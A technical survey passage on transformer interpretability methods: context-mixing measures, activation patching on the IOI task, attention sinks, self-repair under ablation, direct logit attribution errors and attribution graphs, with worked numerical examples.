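Each block mixes tokens much less than the attention weights suggest, because the vectors on the residual path are much longer than those that attention adds. This is partly because heads give a lot of weight to tokens with short value vectors. Normalisation then shrinks attention's contribution a little further. Kobayashi and colleagues note that such weak mixing would explain why, in earlier experiments, replacing the learned weights of many heads with uniform ones hardly changed a model's performance.

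The mixing ratio was higher in early layers than in later ones, with a rank correlation between depth and mixing of −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base. Masked words were an exception in BERT's middle and later layers, where their ratio was 19% to 30%, compared with 15% to 20% overall, probably because the model has to predict them from context.

A low mixing ratio in each layer can still add up to a lot of mixing. If every layer kept 81.2% of a position's own content and none of the lost content returned, 29% would remain after six layers and 8% after twelve. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) also objects that the content a layer keeps is the already mixed vector from the previous layer, not the original word.

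The ratio also seems to conflict with Brunner and colleagues' finding that a token contributes only 30.6% to its own position after one layer. Some of the gap may come from how the two measures add contributions. Suppose a position's own token contributes a vector of length 1, and 57 other tokens each contribute one of length 0.04 in unrelated directions. The other tokens' lengths add up to 2.28, which makes the position's own share 30%. Adding their vectors first gives a context vector about 0.30 long, because unrelated directions largely cancel, and the mixing ratio is only 23%. The first calculation reflects how many tokens have some influence, while the second measures how far their combined contribution moves the vector.

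### Which measures predict the effect of removing a token

Kobayashi and colleagues' main experiments describe the vectors inside the model but do not check the resulting scores against interventions. Two later methods build on the same idea, and their scores were checked this way.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) introduced ALTI, a predecessor of the ALTI-Logit method described earlier, in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. It splits the attention block into the same vectors, but scores each one by how close it is to the block's output y instead of by its length. With Tⱼ as the vector from position j and distances that add up absolute differences, the score is proportional to

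max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − Tⱼ‖₁)

If two positions contribute the vectors (3, 2) and (0, −2), they sum to an output of (3, 0). Scoring by length gives the second vector 36% of the credit. ALTI gives it none, because it is further from the output than the zero vector is. That is sensible for measuring which position the output resembles, but removing the second vector would still change the output to (3, 2). ALTI then multiplies the scores across layers, as rollout does.

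*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes value zeroing, a small intervention that measures how much position i uses position j in a given layer. It sets the value vector of j to zero in every head, recomputes the layer's output at i, and measures the cosine distance from the original output. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights do too. Removing the whole token would change the weights and mix that effect into the result. Unlike ALTI, value zeroing also accounts for the layer's MLP.

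The table combines the two papers' tests, all run on BERT with scores multiplied across layers. The first two columns show the average drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the top-ranked tokens. The last two show the rank correlation between the scores and the effect of blanking out one token at a time, in sentences where a single word determines the correct form of a masked word. The norm-based method uses the vector lengths from Kobayashi and colleagues.

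| Method | Drop, SST-2 | Drop, IMDb | Correlation, before fine-tuning | Correlation, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norm-based, whole attention block | 0.134 | 0.148 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | – | – |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | – | – | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Rollout did worst on the film reviews and had no useful correlation on the other task, so its good results on Abnar and Zuidema's small model did not carry over to BERT. The norm-based method also ranked tokens poorly. Its estimate that each block mixes little could still be correct, because a method can get the total amount of mixing right and still divide it wrongly among tokens.

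ALTI and value zeroing are better choices for tracking tokens through an encoder such as BERT, but a correlation of 0.31 is still weak. Both methods estimate which tokens contributed to the last vector and ignore the final classifier, so they give the same scores whatever class someone wants to explain.

### Following one name through GPT-2

Activation patching can show directly where the information that decides an answer is at each layer. Nanda used it on GPT-2 small, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11, by patching the residual stream on the IOI task. Each patch covered one position at one layer, and the two prompts differed only in the second subject. The table summarises how much of the clean answer each patch restored, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before.

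| Position patched | Before the first layer | In between | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens before the second subject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second subject ("John") | 1 | High until layer 7, low after layer 8 | 0 |
| "gave the bag" | 0 | Low | 0 |
| Final token ("to") | 0 | Low until layer 7, high after layer 8 | 1 |

Many of these results follow from the design and would be the same in any causal language model. Before the first layer, the second subject is the only position where the two prompts differ, so patching it recreates the clean prompt. After the last layer, the next-word logits depend only on the vector at the final token, so patching that vector restores the clean answer and patching any other has no effect. The tokens before the second subject cannot attend to it, so their vectors are identical in both runs at every layer.

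In GPT-2, the decisive information stays at the second subject for more than half of the network, then moves within about two layers without stopping at any of the words on the way. Patching only the first and last layers would miss this and reveal nothing about GPT-2, because those layers show the same pattern in every model.

The map doesn't show what the model does with the information. Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 attention heads in seven classes. In their circuit, one class detects that the name at the second subject has occurred before, and another class, in layers 7 and 8, passes this on to the final token. Nanda points out that the map would look the same if the heads in layers 7 and 8 moved the name itself and later heads compared it with the earlier names.

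At layer 10, a correct attribution gives a high score to the position of "to" and almost none to the second "John". But "to" is the same word in both prompts, so the word itself cannot explain why the answer changed. Gradient estimates of these patches also have errors, but crediting the word "to" with the change would be a mistake even if every score were exact.

The map also casts doubt on a criticism of gradient methods. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* calculated gradient times input for each position at every layer of BERT and found that the word determining the correct answer scored highly only in early layers. A classifier trained on the vector at the masked position extracted the answer increasingly easily in later layers. The two trends had a correlation of −0.96, from which the paper concludes that gradients are unreliable for analysing individual layers. But a position's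 gradient score at a layer measures how much the output depends on that position from that layer onward. If the answer has already moved to the masked position, the score for the original word should fall, just as the effect of patching the second "John" does. We would therefore expect accurate gradients to produce a negative correlation, although the correlation doesn't prove that these gradients were accurate.

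### Attention sinks

Many heads in language models give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so attending to it moves little content. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a first token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 to another token whose value vector has length 2. Their contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.2, so the token with a tenth of the attention contributes more than twice as much.

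In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks are useful because they slow mixing. Without them, repeated attention could make the vectors at different positions too similar to tell apart. A head can do almost nothing by attending to the first token. For example, one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token.

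Sinks are more common in larger models. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. In Llama 3.1, these made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Among small models that they trained, sinks were nearly absent in those trained on very short texts and more common in models trained on longer texts.

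One study tested whether attention sinks limit mixing by changing a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how far the change spread to other positions. The change spread much more without the special token that marks the beginning of a text. However, removing this token may also damage the model in other ways. In a small model from the same study, trained with the token always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma could therefore come from this damage.

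Attention sinks make rollout especially misleading for language models. If every position puts 80% of its attention on the first token in each layer, then after six layers rollout attributes 95% of each later position to the first token. Measures that include the value vectors avoid most of this error.

### Mixing by depth in current language models

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) propose a general pattern in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, based on models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In the first fifth of the layers, heads spread their attention widely. From there to about 85% of the depth, most heads attend to the first token and mix little information between tokens. In the last layers, attention becomes local. The early phase varied in length and in some models covered only the first layer.

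They trace the middle phase to very large activations at the first token, which can be a thousand or more times their usual size. When they removed what the first layer's MLP adds at that token in Llama 3 8B, the large activations did not appear, and the share of heads with a sink in the affected layers fell from 85–100% to zero. This is good evidence that large activations cause sinks in that model.

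The evidence that the middle layers mix little is weaker. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure mixing by the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a head spreads its attention evenly and zero when it attends to a single token. But a head that always attends to the previous token has zero entropy and can still copy a lot of content from one position to the next. The decisive step in the IOI task happens in layers 7 and 8 of 12, well inside what would be the middle phase. A few sharply focused heads can move an answer while most others are inactive.

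The layers where tokens mix most also differ between models. Barbero and colleagues observed that the middle layers of Llama 3.1 were more active than the rest, with fewer attention sinks. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that mixing often peaks early but can also be strong in the middle layers of models with Llama's architecture. It would therefore be wrong to assume that tokens mix only in the early layers of Llama models, one of the most widely studied model families.

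Other studies measured the vectors instead of the attention weights. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) used 262,144 texts to estimate how much information the vectors carried at selected positions in Llama 3.2-1B. At a given position, vectors in deeper layers carried more, which suggests that context keeps accumulating with depth. *KVComm* (2025) removed or kept the vectors of single tokens in two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, while the models answered exam questions. The last token's vector mattered most in later layers, much as in the IOI map.

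Information sometimes moves less directly than it does in that map. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) studied how Qwen3-8B repeats a name or other entity from earlier in a text. When the researchers blocked the words around the entity from attending to it, later tokens were less able to copy it. Yet those words mostly did not store the entity unless they were related to it in meaning. A position can therefore contribute to an answer without containing it, and a search for the entity in each vector would miss that contribution.

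### Image patches that no longer describe their place

A version of the same problem affects heatmaps for vision transformers. Some tokens develop unusually large vectors, mostly in uniform areas of the background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) tested what these tokens contain by classifying whole images from one randomly chosen token. Tokens with large vectors gave much higher accuracy than ordinary ones, but held less information about their own patch. The paper suggests that the model learns to recognise patches that add little and reuses their positions to store information about the whole image.

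A high score for a patch of sky at a late layer may therefore be correct for the vector at that position, even if the sky itself did not affect the prediction. Projecting the score back onto the photograph would then highlight the wrong area.

The proposed remedy is to train the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image and can hold this information instead. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found that a small set of neurons produces the large vectors, and used this to add registers to existing models without retraining them. Registers make the maps cleaner, but a heatmap that shows only the patches leaves out any credit that goes to a register.

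A vector's size does not reliably indicate what it contains. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that, in transformers that generate images, the registers with the largest vectors were the least informative. An image's class could be identified from them only about 2% of the time, compared with about 90% for some other registers. To learn whether a late-layer token still describes its own patch, researchers have to test what the token contains or change the patch and rerun the model.

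## Ablation and direct readout when later layers respond

Two common attribution methods, ablation and direct logit attribution, use no gradients, but their results still depend on the layers after the component being studied. Ablation removes the component and measures how the model's output changes. Direct logit attribution measures how far the component's output vector points towards the answer, as if no later layer used that vector. The two methods can give very different results for the same component, because later layers respond when an earlier output changes.

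### How a later component can hide a removal

Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit of the correct word. When a researcher removes the head, the logit falls by only 0.5, because a later component now contributes 1.5 more than before. This compensation is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

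where Δlogit is the change in the logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, meaning its influence without the help of later components. In the example, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5.

Two very different networks could produce these numbers:

| Network | Head | Later component, before | Logit, before | Later component, after | Logit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
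| Erasure | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the first network, the later component is a backup that becomes active only when the head is ablated. In the second, it normally cancels most of the head's output and stops once that output is removed. The head has a direct effect of 2 and an ablation effect of −0.5 in both networks. To tell the networks apart, a researcher has to check what the later component contributes in the unmodified run.

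### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found one of the first cases of self-repair in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. Heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, other heads they called backup name movers took over much of the copying.

Rushing and Nanda doubt that these backups exist only to take over when the name movers fail, because the same heads also copy names in ordinary text. The backups also began copying names on the IOI task when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backups and name movers may therefore respond to the same signal, which the name movers usually remove after copying the name. The experiment was drastic, however, because giving a later head an earlier stream amounts to deleting every block in between.

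The explanation fits what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream carries a draft of the answer and each layer reduces its remaining error. If one head does not reduce the error, a later head can still correct it. Rushing and Nanda also informally observed some evidence against the hypothesis. Heads that attend to the previous token, and induction heads, which continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, did not seem to be repaired.

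### Whether early components are compensated more

The more layers there are after a component, the more scope they have to compensate for a change in it. In GPT-2 small, ten later layers can respond to a change in the second layer, but only the last MLP and the final normalisation can respond to a change in a last-layer head.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads in seven models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text (resample ablation) and averaged the results over the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. In early layers, average self-repair was negative, meaning that the logit fell by more than the head's direct effect. This happened because later components worked worse without the head, which they call breakage.

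The data therefore don't show that self-repair grows with the number of layers above a head, but they don't rule it out, because the measure covers only the direct effect. Suppose an early head has a direct effect of 0.1, and later components use its output to add another 3 to the logit. If other components replace 2 of that 3 when the head is removed, the logit falls by 1.1. The formula gives −1.1 + 0.1 = −1, which counts as breakage even though the network made up for most of the loss.

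The search for compensating components may have a similar bias. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) note in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that earlier studies searched with direct logit attribution, which becomes less reliable further from the output. They think this is why researchers have found compensating components only in late layers.

Self-repair also varies too much for a fixed percentage per layer to convert an ablation result into a direct effect. In Pythia-410M, one head had large direct effects, but across 5,000 tokens these had no clear relationship to the effect of removing it. On some tokens, compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

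### Repair by normalisation and by neurons

Some self-repair happens even when no later head or MLP changes. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to its length. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and reduces the scale to S′. Everything that remains then counts for more. For a head whose output only reaches the final normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

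Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

The type of ablation affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale fell on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% when the head's output was replaced with its average, and 100% when it was replaced with zeros.

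Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across models and many layers, normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating the average. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Ahmad and colleagues measured changes in selected later components on a single task.

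MLP neurons also contribute, often by erasure. When Rushing and Nanda removed a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated the most usually had a negative direct effect that became less negative. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible varied by prompt. In the Pythia-160M test, no neuron was among the ten that compensated the most on more than 16% of tokens, so a list of compensating neurons from one prompt may not be much use for another.

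### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is generally the release of existing opposition, as in the erasure network above. They tested this on true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They gradually moved these neurons from their values on one statement to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much each later component then contributed to the verdict.

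They describe the results with a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the original activation, 0 for the midpoint between the two statements and −1 for the opposite activation. E is the later component's contribution, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the changed neurons, and γ is the strength of the connection. In the erasure network, own would be 0 and γ would be −1.5, so the later component would contribute −1.5 at λ = 1, −0.75 at λ = 0.5 and nothing at λ = 0. If a component switched on only after losing the signal, its contribution would stay flat and then rise as λ fell.

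Of the 81 later components tested (neurons and other single directions in the weights), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so the component opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values left out of the fit, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven had negative slopes.

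This is good evidence that much of the apparent backup behaviour on these two tasks is erasure, but it isn't enough to support the broader claim that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues studied narrow tasks and chose components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Their result doesn't explain why repair of the same head varies so much between tokens of ordinary text.

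### Outputs that the next layer partly reverses

Later layers also often erase part of what earlier layers wrote when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers tended to add opposing vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. At that similarity, if the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

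The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on layers and found that the next layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. This is evidence that the next layer responds to the previous one, rather than the two opposing each other only because both respond to something earlier.

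Reading a layer's output directly can therefore credit the layer with content that the next layer removes. The size of this error for a particular answer is unknown because the cosine similarity describes the whole vector, not just the part that affects one logit. The next layer also cancels some directions and reinforces others.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. Much of the research on self-repair uses GPT-2, so those results may be a poor guide to how early and middle layers interact in Llama or Gemma.

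### When direct and indirect effects cancel

Attribution patching also becomes less accurate when direct and indirect effects oppose each other. Suppose patching an early neuron has a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −1.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient estimate is right about the direct effect but overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 2 − 1.995 = 0.005, which is 20 times too small. If the indirect effect were +1.9 instead, the same percentage error would change the estimated total by only 2.4%.

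Kramár and colleagues developed GradDrop to find components that cancellation hides. AtP* combines it with the softmax correction. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through everything that layer adds to the residual stream. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

In a four-layer network, suppose the neuron is in layer 1 and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 3:

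| Blocked layer | Routes that remain | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 |
| 2 | Direct route and layer 3 | 0.005 |
| 3 | Direct route only | 2 |
| 4 | Direct route and layer 3 | 0.005 |

The GradDrop score is 2.01 / 3 = 0.67. This is far above the true effect of 0.1, so the score is useful for deciding which components to patch but not for estimating their effects. In a network with 36 layers, the single large value would have less weight, so the score would be about 0.06.

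Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on neurons in Pythia-12B, using the Barcelona and Beijing prompts described earlier. To check whether cancellation had caused the errors, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. For the three most serious omissions that GradDrop corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect.

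A ratio of 5.35 means that, if the direct and total effects have the same sign, the indirect effect is −4.35 times the total. Overstating the indirect effect by 23% would reduce the estimate of the total to zero. At a ratio of 12.2, a 9% overstatement would do the same. These two neurons fit the explanation well. The third has no direct effect, so if cancellation was the cause, the cancellation must have been between different indirect routes.

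Cancellation requires an indirect effect, so it cannot affect a component whose output goes straight to the final normalisation. Earlier components have more routes through which effects could cancel, but three neurons are too few to show how cancellation varies with depth.

GradDrop needs a backward pass for each layer, although reusing intermediate results nearly halves the work. It is most useful for a single pair of prompts. Cancellation often depends on the exact prompt, so averaging over many pairs reduces the problem. When averaging this way, Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

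### Reading a component's output directly

Because every head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, direct logit attribution can score each output separately. If c is a component's output, u is the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of the correct word, and S is the normalisation scale from the unmodified run, the component's score is

DLA = (c · u) / S

This takes little compute, since one run of the model gives every component's score. But it keeps S fixed, even though S would change if the component were missing. The true direct effect is the drop in the logit after subtracting c from the final stream and normalising again, with all other components unchanged.

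For example, suppose the final stream is (3, 4), the logit is the first number divided by the vector's length, and a component contributed (2, 1). The component's direct logit attribution is 2/5 = 0.4. Without the component, the stream is (1, 3) and the logit falls from 0.6 to 0.316, so the true direct effect is 0.284. The attribution is 41% too high because it holds the vector's length fixed at 5.

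*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports this error for attention heads in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a copy with extra training but unchanged normalisation, it was 58%. In the copy without normalisation, it was exactly 0%, because the logits are then a linear function of the final stream. Removing normalisation did not improve attribution patching, so the two methods have different main sources of error.

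The 49% figure combines heads from all layers and doesn't show which layers are worst. A researcher can also avoid it without changing the model, by subtracting each head's output from the final stream and repeating only the last normalisation and matrix multiplication.

Even when measured exactly, a component's direct effect leaves out everything the component does through later layers. The IOI heads that detect the repeated name write at the second "John", not at the last token, so their direct effect on the next-word prediction is exactly zero, although they are a necessary part of the circuit. Low direct effects in early layers are therefore not evidence that those layers are unimportant.

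### Why early changes barely register in a direct readout

A recent experiment shows how little of an early change points towards the output. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, gave five Qwen and Llama models 500 yes-or-no questions about short passages. They deleted one sentence at a time and measured the change Δz in the normalised residual stream at every layer. They then calculated how much of that change lay along v, the direction that separates the logits of "true" and "false":

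Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v)

The change reached roughly its full size, ‖Δz‖, within about the first tenth of the layers and then stayed roughly constant. The part along v was about 0.05 to 0.1 throughout the first half of the network, then grew by a factor of 10 to 100 in the last 30% of layers because the change turned towards v. If ‖Δz‖ is 10 and ‖v‖ is 1, raising the cosine from 0.01 to 0.3 increases the part along v from 0.1 to 3.

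Deleting the sentence therefore had a clear effect on early layers that a direct readout would mostly miss. Chlenski and colleagues measured how the whole stream responded to a change in the input, not the outputs of single heads or MLPs. Still, the finding is a good reason to distrust direct readouts in the first half of these models, where information about the answer can lie in directions that only later layers convert into logits.

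### Whether compensation is an error

Ablation and direct effects answer different questions, and the backup and erasure networks show why it matters which one a researcher asks.

| Question about the head | Backup | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it write directly towards the answer? | 2 | 2 |
| How much would the logit fall without it? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| How much does it add to the logit in the normal run, after any erasure? | 2 | 0.5 |

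The second answer is the right one for finding out whether deleting the head would disable a behaviour, and it includes compensation. Explaining how the network produced its output requires the third. In the erasure network, ablation gives the third answer correctly and the direct effect is misleading. In the backup network, the reverse is true. The estimate of 0.005 for an effect of 0.1 is therefore a measurement error, but compensation in itself is not.

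An ablation can still cause compensation that is weak evidence of how the network normally behaves. Replacing an output with zeros may put the network into a state that no text would produce, and it changes the normalisation scale as a side effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation scale constant.

They also think self-repair only slightly hinders finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head tends to stay near the top of the ranking even if ablation understates its effect. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be misranked, especially if later layers compensate for some much more than for others. For those, it is worth comparing the ablation result with the exact direct effect and, where the two differ, removing the component together with the later ones that responded.

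## Tracing a decision from the input through every layer

To explain how an input led to an output, a researcher must join many scores into a chain. In the IOI task, the chain might run from the second "John" to a head that detects the repeated name, then to a head that copies "Mary", and then to the logit. Errors build up from link to link, so the account of the whole decision can be poor even if each link is fairly accurate.

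### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps such chains for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built these graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, the company where they worked. The method has five steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reproduces the outputs of the model's MLPs from a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.
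2. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention weights and normalisation scales. The graph treats both as constants.
3. Subtract the transcoder's version of each MLP output from the true one, and add the difference back as a constant called an error node.
4. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error node contributes to each later feature and to the output.
5. Remove the nodes with little influence, group similar features by hand, and test the result by changing features in the original model.

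The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs and no error nodes, on prompts they had chosen because the original model completed them correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The top predictions of the two models matched on half of these prompts. Adding the error nodes and stored values makes the outputs match exactly on every prompt by construction, so this match is not evidence that the graph follows the same steps as the model.

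Fixing the attention weights and normalisation scales makes the interactions between features linear. The edge from a source s to a target t is

Aₛₜ = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ adds up the linear routes between the two. The incoming edges add up to the target's value before its activation threshold. Suppose two features have activations of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2 into the target, and an error node contributes 0.4. The target receives 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8. Half of that net value comes from the error node, which has no incoming edges, so nobody can trace it back any further.

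The 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contained a path from each of the last three words to features that promote its initial. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of a word's features, the features for its initial became weaker. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, which fits a graph with separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum.

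### What the interventions confirm

Some of this agreement is almost automatic, because with attention fixed, changing a feature nearly always changes the features directly connected to it as the graph predicts. Effects further along the path are the real test of the graph's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and they often had to push features well below zero to change the answer.

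A broader test removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that the graphs identify many real connections. But the interventions kept attention fixed, as the graphs do, so they could not reveal any effects that depend on changes in attention.

Some of those omissions are important. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph for Haiku connected the earlier "Sally" to the answer but did not show why an attention head attended to it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to features for that option's label but omitted the step that selected 1945.

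Error nodes can also hide most of a decision. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, for malicious code. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what in the request had led to the refusal. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic says only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the model's steps.

### How errors build up along a path

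If each step of a path captures 90% of the influence and the losses are independent, ten steps capture 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 99% per step, ten steps would capture about 90%.

In a real model, the losses at different steps may not be independent. Suppose the influence consists of 100 equal strands and each step misses ten. After ten steps, 90 strands remain if every step misses the same ten, but none remain if every step misses a different ten. A transcoder that has no feature for some concept may miss it at every layer, which is closer to the first case. Errors can also offset each other. Overestimating one link by 10% and underestimating the next by 10% leaves the product only 1% too low. So the 35% figure illustrates how quickly losses can build up, but it is not an estimate for any real model.

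Ameisen and colleagues report two scores that show the effect of path length. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score measures how much of the total influence on the output traces back to the input tokens. They compared cross-layer transcoders with ordinary ones, whose features each contribute to only one layer. They report the scores for one prompt and the path lengths for another.

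| Transcoder | Completeness | Average path length | Completeness to the power of path length | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The fourth column shows the share that would remain if the losses at each step were independent. It is close to the measured replacement score in both rows, although two graphs are too few to establish a rule. The transcoders capture almost the same share at each step, but the cross-layer one loses much less in total because its paths are shorter.

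A shorter path is easier to read but can place a computation at the wrong layers. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path through Copenhagen features at successive layers, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed these steps into features at layer 1. If the original model does strengthen the concept layer by layer, the shorter graph puts that computation in the wrong place.

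A more direct test is to make the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement, and compare how it spreads. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The agreement got worse with every further layer. The direction of the effect drifted gradually, while its size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues fixed attention in both models here too, so the comparison leaves out any disagreement about where heads attend. The evidence therefore supports an edge between neighbouring layers much better than a claim about what a feature does ten layers later.

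*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar result for image classification with ViT-B/32. Accuracy stayed close to the original model's when transcoders replaced the MLPs in late layers, but fell when they replaced the MLPs in all layers for all tokens. The paper suggests that early layers may be harder to replace, but replacing every layer also gives errors more layers to build up over. *DifFRACT* (2026) warns that small errors in an image generator can accumulate over 16 layers and four rounds of image refinement, so it compares the model's final outputs as well as those of single blocks.

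Another approach is to build the model so that part of the chain is exact. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B with a layer of concepts between the transformer and the output. Each logit is an exact sum of contributions from this layer, including a part for information that the named concepts do not cover. The model scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. But only the step from concepts to logits is exact. The concepts still depend on every transformer layer below them, so tracing them back to the input remains difficult.

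### Testing the assumption of fixed attention

Several methods besides attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed, including CP-LRP and ALTI-Logit. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how much of an intervention's effect remains under this simplification. They tested six models, with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, on 78 tasks, many of them about grammar. For each pair of sentences, they copied the whole residual stream vector at one position and layer from one run into the other. They then repeated the patch while holding all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run.

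With attention frozen, the patches kept 90% of their summed effect across 18,221 combinations of model, task, layer and part of the sentence. On these tasks, most of the effect therefore came from content carried by the existing attention pattern rather than from changes in where the heads attended.

However, the total can hide large individual errors. It would also be 0.90 if 90 of 100 equal patches kept their whole effect and the other ten lost all of it. The sum also includes patches near the output, where few attention layers remain to respond. When we want to know why a head attended to a particular word, as in prompts like "Aunt Sally", the missing tenth of the effect could contain the whole explanation.

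The result was quite different for directions learned by distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying only the part of the vector along it produces the other sentence's answer. Freezing attention removed 39% of the summed effect of these patches and 58% of the amount by which their effect exceeded that of copying the whole vector.

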